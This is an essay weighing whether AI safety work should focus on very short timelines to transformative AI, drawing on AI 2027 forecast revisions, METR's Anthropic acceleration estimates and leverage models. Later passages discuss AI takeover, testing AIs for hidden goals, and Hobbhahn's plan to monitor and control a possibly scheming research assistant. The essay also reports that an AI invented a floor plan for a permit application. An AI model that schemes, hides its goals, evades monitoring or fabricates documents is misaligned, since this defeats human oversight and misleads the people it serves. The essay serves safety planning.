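# Should AI safety strategy focus on worlds where transformative AI arrives very soon?

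## What "short timelines" means and how likely forecasters think they are

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing harm on a very large scale. Much of its planning concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with civilisation-scale effects, such as doubling the rate of technological progress or being able to take over if its goals differ from those its makers intended. People in the field disagree about how soon such AI will arrive, and therefore about how much of their work should assume it is only a few years away.

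A safety group with money for one new activity could test ways of monitoring today's AI agents, which would produce results in one year, or set up a training programme for new researchers, which would take eight. The programme is an example of field-building, the slow work of recruiting and training people and founding organisations. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the programme will have achieved almost nothing. If it arrives in 2045, the programme's graduates will have had a decade in the field, while the monitoring project may have produced methods for systems that nobody uses any more.

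Both camps accept the same rule for making this choice. The value of an effort is the sum, over all possible arrival dates, of probability times leverage:

V = Σ P(t) × L(t)

Leverage, L(t), is how much the effort would improve the outcome if transformative AI arrived at date t. To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose the monitoring project is worth 4 units if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2034 and 2 units if it arrives later, while the training programme is worth 0 units in the first case and 10 in the second. Let p be the probability of arrival by the end of 2034, which is the only one of these quantities that forecasts provide. The project's expected value is then 2 + 2p and the programme's is 10 − 10p, so the project is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. If the project were worth 16 units instead of 4 in the early case, it would be the better choice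 whenever p is above one third.

A person's timelines are their beliefs about when AI will reach a stated milestone, best given as a probability for each period. The milestone here is the full automation of AI research. Short timelines put it by about the end of 2027, medium timelines by 2035 and long ones by 2045. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out in a 2025 essay on "long" timelines that ten to twenty years once counted as short. "Hedging" means spending some effort on dates earlier or later than the one a plan is built around. For example, a group that expects AI in 2028 can hedge by training people for 2040.

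### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known short-timelines forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads this small forecasting group and wrote the scenario with Lifland and colleagues. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace, and in February China steals the model. Over the rest of that year, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. This last stretch, from the automation of AI research to AI far beyond human ability, is called the takeoff.

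AI 2027 describes its account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because that part mostly extends straight lines on computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. It says the takeoff could plausibly run five times slower or faster than depicted. The scenario uses 2027 because that was the single most likely year in the forecast. The median was well after that, because the forecast had a long tail of late dates.

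The project has since revised its dates several times and changed which milestone it puts first. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Of the three milestones, this one is closest to full automation of AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

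| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder (median) | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The December dates came with a new model and were later than the project's earlier ones. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events and found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on a standard coding benchmark were behind the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of it. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start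 from January to December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, with more data, the 65% figure had risen to about 75%.

In the spring, forecast dates began to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This second change was a judgement about how much capability is needed, which the trend in time horizons can't determine.

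*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median was earlier because it combined several methods. Lifland's forecast had a wide spread, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would exist before October 2070.

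Three months later, the forecasts had converged sharply toward earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The update's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows AI development, whether by a pause or by pacing (deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances).

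### What METR measured at Anthropic

The largest single reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR independently evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

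METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The yearly gain went from about 15 points to about 29, as 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other choices in the analysis give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

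METR guessed that AI doing AI research accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration. It called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

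A doubling in the rate of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how large; Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. Finding better algorithms takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure today to around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Each step rests on a simplifying assumption, and Cotra says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

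This helps to explain why the news surprised the forecasters. Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. On the August inputs, coding uplift would have grown from 2 to only about 2.5 in three months, which is far below Cotra's 10, even allowing for the difference between coding and research labour as a whole. Lifland and colleagues considered whether their parameters or the model's structure were at fault, but reached no firm conclusion.

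They then estimated a new date in several ways. A linear extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. Most of these methods draw on data from one company and several depend on the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

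In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested instead, in a running thread of comments called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have received the same one-off boost as OpenAI, a year late. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length, and nobody credited AI with that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025. The public data cannot rule this explanation out, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. But the explanation weakens the case for late 2027 less than it might seem to, because the linear extrapolation to that date assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it.

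It affects the expectation of a runaway takeoff more, which Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, treats as a separate question in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A twofold speed-up from extra labour refutes the strongest claims that scarce compute will hold research back, but leaves open whether it will do so a little later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also did not go as far as the AI Futures Project, putting the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

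### The case for later dates

In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, reviewed the code behind *AI 2027* and objected mainly to its "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a fixed date, and the skill an AI starts with or needs to reach hardly affects the forecast. Titotal found little justification for the curve and little testing of the model against data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that defends the use of such forecasts, accepts much of this; its writer had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. The lesson for a safety group is to prefer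 plans that work across a wide range of dates to plans tuned to a model's median.

The critique exposed real flaws in the 2025 model, and Lifland released a corrected version. It doesn't fully apply to the 2026 forecasts, which use different inputs, but the November episode supports titotal's general point that these models are fragile. A model that assigned a 4% probability to something that happened three months later was badly wrong, even though this time its forecast was too late rather than too early.

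Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), dispute that gains in AI capability lead quickly to upheaval. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions must reorganise around a technology before it changes much, and because safety-critical uses demand caution. They recommend that safety workers build resilience, meaning defences and institutions that limit the damage from accidents and misuse wherever these occur. METR's numbers do little to weaken this argument, since a benchmark score at one laboratory doesn't measure how fast people adopt AI. The argument is weaker against dangers that arise inside the laboratory, before anyone adopts the technology.

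Ege Erdil's 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, disputes the feedback loop. It argues that research needs experiments and data as well as clever researchers, so if only the researchers were automated, progress would still be limited by compute. Erdil also argues that coding and mathematics suit current methods, while most valuable work needs skills that remain much harder to train. If that is right, the training programme has ample time to produce results, and work tied to today's models and companies will soon be out of date. Davidson's reading of the METR report counts against a strong version of the compute argument, but the argument about skills has held up better.

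Training works best where a computer can check the result at once, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how far the gains carry over to messier work. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, listed this among four open questions in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, July 2026). Wiblin described a café in Stockholm whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in the two months an AI managed it. The AI hired staff and arranged the electricity supply, but it also forgot food orders and invented a floor plan for a permit application. The other open questions are how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself unaided, whether current methods miss some crucial ability, and how much automated research would speed up progress when chips are scarce. Wiblin found fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible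 in 2028, but still saw a real chance of a slower course into the mid-2030s.

Several well-known people have since shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews did much to spread the view that AI needed further breakthroughs, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends, and by November he was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

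### How far to trust the forecasters

The largest survey of AI researchers gives much later dates. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. The wording mattered a great deal, since the 50% date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. Both milestones are broader than the automation of AI research, and the researchers answered three years before the METR assessment, so disagreement explains only part of the gap between 2047 and 2027.

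The survey's history is a reason to discount the late dates somewhat. When AI Impacts asked an earlier group of researchers the question about tasks in 2022, their combined answer was 2060. Little more than a year later, the date had moved 13 years closer. Close observers have also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

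Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction, though. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Respondents to a forecasting survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite also overestimated progress on the coding benchmark, predicting 88% by the end of that year when the true figure was 81%, but they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by half. Forecasters can only be scored on questions that have resolved, and these concern benchmarks and revenue much more than the messy work on which the sceptics base their case. Even benchmarks are becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

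The forecasts don't support a precise number, but they do support a probability of short timelines substantial enough that a plan which fails if AI research is automated in 2027 or 2028 is a bad plan. The safety group's training programme needs eight years to produce results, so what matters for the group is p, the chance of transformative AI before the end of 2034. A slip from 2027 to 2030 would still fall within that period. Lifland's August forecast, the most cautious of the three authors' forecasts, already gave about even odds of an Automated Coder before 2030. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of their broader milestone only by 2047, well after the programme would have produced results. Given the range between those two views, p could be above or below either one third or two thirds, and which threshold applies depends on leverage.

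## In which worlds safety work achieves most

How much safety work achieves depends on the kind of work as well as on when transformative AI arrives. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considered which work against human extinction and comparable disasters should come early and which should wait. He noted that distant dangers are hard to see clearly. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, only for companies to build another kind, or for mainstream researchers to solve the same problem in their ordinary work. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

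Other work gains from an early start. A field that corrects a mistaken course early wastes less effort, and someone who acquires a skill or political influence early can use it for longer. An hour of movement-building might bring in a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage depends on the one before, so adding people late can't fully make up for lost years. Ord was least sure how much this last reason mattered.

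In 2014, experts' median estimate for the arrival of roughly human-level AI was 2040, so Ord recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, with more direct research afterwards. That decade ended in 2024, so even someone who still accepts the 2014 estimate should now be moving towards direct research. Someone who expects AI in 2030 has little time left for preparation.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, found a reason to give early worlds more weight than their probability alone would justify. When nobody knows whether a problem needs ten researcher-years or ten thousand, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work the problem will have received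 by its deadline. Less work fits in before a near deadline, so each extra year counts for more. Cotton-Barratt compared AI that comes "soon" (S, within twenty years of 2015) with AI that comes "later" (L, in the fifty years after that):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of a little extra work, p the probability of each case, n how relevant present work will prove, and r the total resources each problem will receive. Median estimates from people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave factors of 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for resources, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

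Cotton-Barratt built another model that deliberately errs the other way, by assuming that all work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, someone who makes it 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger at the deadline, so a distant deadline no longer shrinks their share of the total. The model therefore compares how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes later-focused work about 1.5 times as valuable. The inputs varied widely, with estimates of how much more work the later problem would eventually receive ranging from 1.4 to 30 times.

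Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035. Someone who now thinks arrival is equally likely before and after that date would change the odds of early arrival from 0.22 to 1, and the two models would then give ratios of 15 and 3 in favour of early worlds. These ratios overstate the shift towards early worlds, because far more people work on near-term AI now than in 2015, so early worlds are less neglected.

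### The case for weighting early worlds

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, asked LessWrong readers whether to favour plans for short or long timelines, leaving aside which was more likely. Kokotajlo leaned towards weighting short timelines "a bit more than credences alone would suggest". If AI came soon, fewer people would have worked on its safety, and people in the field already knew staff at the companies likely to build it. If it came later, a less sympathetic company or a government might be in charge, perhaps in Asia, where Kokotajlo had almost no contacts. A war or other catastrophe could also make long preparation worthless.

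If a field's effort grows by 10% a year, it does about 9 times as much work in twenty years as in five. At 25% growth, it does about 42 times as much. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, if we ignore work already done, an extra year of direct research is therefore worth 9 to 42 times as much with a five-year deadline as with a twenty-year one.

The logarithmic rule fails if the problem is known to require a minimum amount of work. If making AI safe takes at least fifteen years of successive discoveries, extra work in a five-year world achieves nothing, however few people are doing it. High risk therefore makes extra work more valuable only where there is still a realistic chance of lowering that risk. Kokotajlo accepted this principle during the discussion. If humanity has a 1% chance of success without early warning accidents and a 10% chance with them, it probably makes sense to plan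 for the worlds where they happen.

Readers also doubted that anyone could predict which companies would build transformative AI first. Kokotajlo gave OpenAI a 40% chance and DeepMind 20% if it came within seven years, and one reader replied that a well-funded team at another technology company or a trading firm might build it first. Anthropic, whose internal data changed the forecasts most in November 2026, did not exist in 2020. Work that targets today's companies is much more likely to reach the right ones if transformative AI arrives in 2028 than if it arrives in 2033.

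Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a 2026 blog post, applies such arguments to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. It assumes the degree makes each later year of work 40% more effective until the end of 2036. The post uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% after that. In a simple calculation, the student loses 15 points by studying and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth doing. The post then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because those worlds are neglected and easier to target. This raises the loss to 45 points, which outweighs the gain of 18.

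Any multiplier above 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2 makes it better for the student to start work at once. The post's author adapted the threefold weight from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and concedes that it may be totally wrong. But the conclusion would hold even if the weight were half as large.

### What a safer future is worth

These arguments all measure leverage by how much risk an effort removes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published in January, also asks how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. The note distinguishes two kinds of impact:

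- takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of a future without takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in the value of that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Trajectory work, such as preventing a coup by a small group that controls powerful AI, is wasted if AI takes over anyway. The high risk of takeover in worlds with short timelines is therefore a reason for people doing this work to focus on worlds with longer timelines.

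*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the same note, assigns a value of 0 to a future under AI takeover and 1 to the best achievable future. Its two authors, listed as Mia and Will, each estimated the chances of clearing four hurdles and multiplied them together. Each estimate assumes that humanity has avoided takeover and cleared the earlier hurdles.

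| Chance of clearing the hurdle | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't seize nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

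Mia's values are four to five times Will's, but this hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends on the ratio between each author's values for the two years. Mia rates the future as 29% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and Will rates it as 54% more valuable. The main threat in the 2027 world is a fast takeoff that lets a few people seize power. By 2045, the values fall to 0.14 for Mia and 0.043 for Will, mainly because both authors think that China is more likely to lead by then and that extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does.

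Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points by preparing for the 2027 world, or by 1 point by preparing for the 2035 world. On Mia's figures, the 2027 work scores higher, at 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.315 against 0.27. On Will's, the 2035 work scores slightly higher, at 0.068 against 0.066. We then multiply each score by the probability of its world. The probabilities below are invented, and the remaining 40% is for other dates.

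| Probability of each world | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for 2027, 40% for 2035 | 0.063 | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| 40% for 2027, 20% for 2035 | 0.126 | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.014 |

If one world is twice as likely as the other, it is the better one to focus on by both Mia's and Will's figures, because the leverage scores differ by only 17% for Mia and 3% for Will. Leverage would determine the choice only if the researcher thought the two worlds were about equally likely or could do far more in one than in the other.

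Forethought calls its note rough and says that estimates made on another day could easily have put the highest value on short timelines. It considers its numbers less important than the need to take the value of the future into account. The estimates depend heavily on its assumption that later arrival would bring a slower takeoff, because the fastest feedback loops are the most likely to be automated early. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that later arrival would bring a faster takeoff, because computing power would accumulate until a new idea suddenly put it to use. If that is right, later worlds are more dangerous than Forethought assumes.

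Forethought recommends different timelines for different groups. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should favour the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range when working to prevent takeover. Funders should aim nearer 2035, because new projects can't spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years, and a slower takeoff might let funders pay for large amounts of trustworthy AI labour. People who want to improve the long-run future should tentatively plan for 2045, when they think humanity is likelier to have avoided takeover.

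When the note appeared, the two-year end of that range was the start of 2028. A researcher who begins in December 2026 has about a year before the 2027 scenario ends, so an eighteen-month project has almost no leverage in that scenario, regardless of the general argument for short timelines.

### Broad timelines and the price of being late

Ord now argues for "broad timelines", which means planning for a wide range of arrival dates rather than assuming an early or late one. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred. He gave these estimates four months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which might reasonably shift the early part of the distribution.

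If AI arrives later, the world will also have changed more. If it arrives in 2028, the US president and the leading companies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, China might make its own advanced chips, a crash might have ruined some of today's leading companies, and mass unemployment might have made slowing AI down popular. Ord concludes that people should be less willing to tailor plans to present conditions, or to compromise their principles to please those now in power.

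Ord had thought it was too late to write another book, but reconsidered after calculating its expected value. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book would therefore keep 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline. Someone whose best option is several times as good as the next best should usually still choose it despite a 20% loss.

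Suppose a quick project is worth Q, and a slow one is worth S if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that AI arrives first, the slow project's expected value is (1 − p)S, so it is the better choice when S/Q is above 1/(1 − p). To break even, the slow project must be 1.25 times as valuable as the quick one when p is 20%, twice as valuable at 50% and about 3.3 times as valuable at 70%. This assumes that the quick project always finishes in time and is worth the same whenever AI arrives.

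The case for focusing on short timelines rests on the quick project being worth more when AI comes early. If it is worth k times as much in early worlds as in late ones, and p is the probability that AI comes early, then the slow project must be worth 1 + kp/(1 − p) times as much as the quick one in late worlds to match its expected value. With Multiplier's threefold weight (k = 3), the requirement rises to 1.75 times at p = 20% and 8 times at p = 70%.

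The same formula applies to the safety group choosing between a monitoring project and a training programme. The programme was worth five times as much as the monitoring project in late worlds. With k = 3, it is the better choice if the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2034 is below 57%. Cotton-Barratt's medians for relevance and neglect imply a k of 1.5 × 10 = 15, which lowers the threshold to 21%. Ord's dates put that chance between 20% and 50%, so Ord would favour the programme if k is 3 and almost certainly the monitoring project if k is 15.

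### Whether short-timelines work keeps its value

Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on short timelines, because those scenarios are neglected and easy to target. Greenblatt also argued that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival does if AI comes early. Forethought partly agrees, since researchers who gather around an urgent problem can move on to others later.

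Even if short-timelines work transfers well, some long-term work can't be put off because it takes years to finish. An eight-year programme that starts in 2026 finishes in 2034, and one that starts in 2029 finishes in 2037. If AI arrives in 2036, the three-year delay removes all of the programme's value. Treaties, new research fields and senior government careers also take years to build. Transfer matters for deciding which people to divert to them from urgent work, but it isn't a reason to postpone them all.

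Short-timelines work can also do harm in worlds where transformative AI arrives later, if people justify the work with a date that then passes. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a large effort that conveyed confidence in early AI could look silly when the danger did not appear on time, and that the field would then struggle to get attention for the later danger, which was more likely. Ord expects some of this in 2027, since many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. The lost credibility would matter in worlds where the field still needed governments to listen. Nobody in this debate has measured this harm, which comes more from how people describe their reasons than from the work itself. A group can test monitoring tools because AI might arrive by 2028 without claiming that it will.

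Some slow research may keep part of its value even if transformative AI arrives early. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that human researchers could hand unfinished theory to AIs that do research. People could then ask the AIs to pursue a partly developed idea, and would rely less on the AIs' judgement about what to study. Nesov had in mind work such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which might take humans decades to make practical.

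Critics in the discussion pointed out that this works only if people can trust the AI, and only if someone with enough computing power chooses to pursue the theory. One of them accepted that such research keeps some value if AI arrives early, but guessed that the value would fall about tenfold. On that guess, at p = 70%, the simple break-even for a slow project drops from 3.3 to 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 2.7. That helps theory a little, but not a treaty, which needs governments to agree, or a training programme whose students have yet to learn the subject.

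### Why the field should spread its effort

If everyone in the field accepted the same forecast and chose the project with the highest expected value, they could all end up preparing for the same year. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* argues for working on worlds where AI arrives in 20 or 50 years as well as those where it arrives within 10. It warns that even if the consensus is correct, projects that help in 30 years but not in 10 will get nothing if each funder supports only the few projects ranked highest.

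Diminishing returns help determine how far a field should favor work on early arrival. Suppose a field has 100 people, early arrival has a 70% chance, and the benefit of work on each case grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it. With x people on the early case, one more adds about 0.7/x to the expected benefit, compared with 0.3/(100 − x) for one more on the late case. These are equal at x = 70, so the field should divide its people in proportion to the probabilities. If success in the early case counts three times as much, the split moves to about 88 and 12. Even then, some people should work on the late case, because the first few there achieve more than the last few added to the early case. This calculation covers only work that must start now, because people can do the rest later if AI has not arrived.

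No individual needs to split their week 88 to 12. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recommends that people specialise: those who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. Each person's best next step depends partly on how many others are already preparing for the same date, but the evidence on that is poor. Ord suspects that the safety community focuses somewhat too much on early arrival and governments far too little, but admits that the full range of work is hard to know. *Multiplier*, which puts 44% of the leverage-weighted importance before 2029, suggests that the field's present division of effort may be about right.

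## Plans written for a short deadline

How much a safety group could achieve if transformative AI arrives very soon depends on its plan. Since 2022, several people have published plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years. They disagree most about who has to act: a cautious company, the US government, safety staff inside the leading labs, or campaigners who want those labs to slow down.

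### Planning for a world like today's

In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named this kind of planning "nearcasting". It means asking how people should handle transformative AI if someone built it soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky thought this assumption made strategy more concrete. For example, how a company should check its AI for hidden goals depends on how it trained the AI and how close its rivals are. A nearcaster fills in those details from the present, works out an answer, and asks which likely changes would overturn it. Nearcasting also covers the case that leaves the least time to prepare, and people can repeat it as the facts change.

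Karnofsky applied the method to Magma, a fictional company that could build transformative AI within a year using the training methods of 2022. Magma had between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy something similar. It would spend that time giving its AIs more accurate feedback, using some of them to check others, and testing them for dangerous behaviour. He concluded that the risk was serious but that such precautions could lower it.

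Magma's lead is the weakest assumption. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Google DeepMind's public models had largely caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's by November, after trailing far behind them six months earlier. DeepMind's unreleased models may still lag, but a company that wanted to stop and run tests today could not count on a six-month lead.

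Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, relied on the US government instead. Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, thought AGI, meaning AI that could do the work of an AI researcher, was plausible by 2027. He argued that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold together, and that if both trends continued, they would soon produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

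Aschenbrenner wanted the labs to secure their research immediately, because he expected their most important secrets to leak to China within a year or two. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The US could then use part of its lead over China to work on safety. It would have time to stop and study a dangerous result if it were two years ahead, but almost none if it were only two months ahead.

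The plan could intensify the race that Aschenbrenner feared. If China's leaders believed that an American project would soon give the US overwhelming military power, they would have strong reason to spend more, steal more and take more risks. That would shrink the American lead, and with it the time Aschenbrenner wanted to reserve for safety. He thought China would race anyway once it grasped the stakes, and the plan depends more on that guess than on the 2027 date. His advice on security is easier to defend, because a country that wants to slow down also needs to stop rivals from stealing its models.

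### Hobbhahn's plan for a lab that won't wait

Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a lab that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He wanted to have a good answer ready for such a lab and found the existing lists, including Karnofsky's, insufficient for the stakes.

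Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI would replace a top researcher at a leading lab in 2027, and that labs would run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. Hobbhahn thought that anyone who gave this schedule more than a 10% chance should want a plan for it. The plan assumes that researchers improve their present tools but make no breakthrough, and that governments at most turn some voluntary commitments into law.

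Hobbhahn set two minimum goals and expected a catastrophe by default if the lab missed either:

- **Secure model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Hobbhahn asked for at least SL4, the fourth of five security levels on a scale from the RAND Corporation, by the time AI can replace a top researcher.
- **A first AI research assistant that is not scheming successfully.** Scheming means pursuing goals of its own while hiding them from the people in charge. The assistant in question is the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold.

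A lab that met both goals could keep the model private and use it to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. The results would help make the next model safe.

The measures come in two layers, and Layer 1 contains those Hobbhahn considered indispensable. Labs should keep their models reasoning in readable text that reflects the models' real reasons, even if this doubles the cost of normal use. If this works, they should rely mainly on monitoring that reasoning and the models' actions. Otherwise, they should rely mainly on control, which means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it is scheming. Layer 1 also includes security, better evaluations and research on why models scheme. One suggestion was to search 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming.

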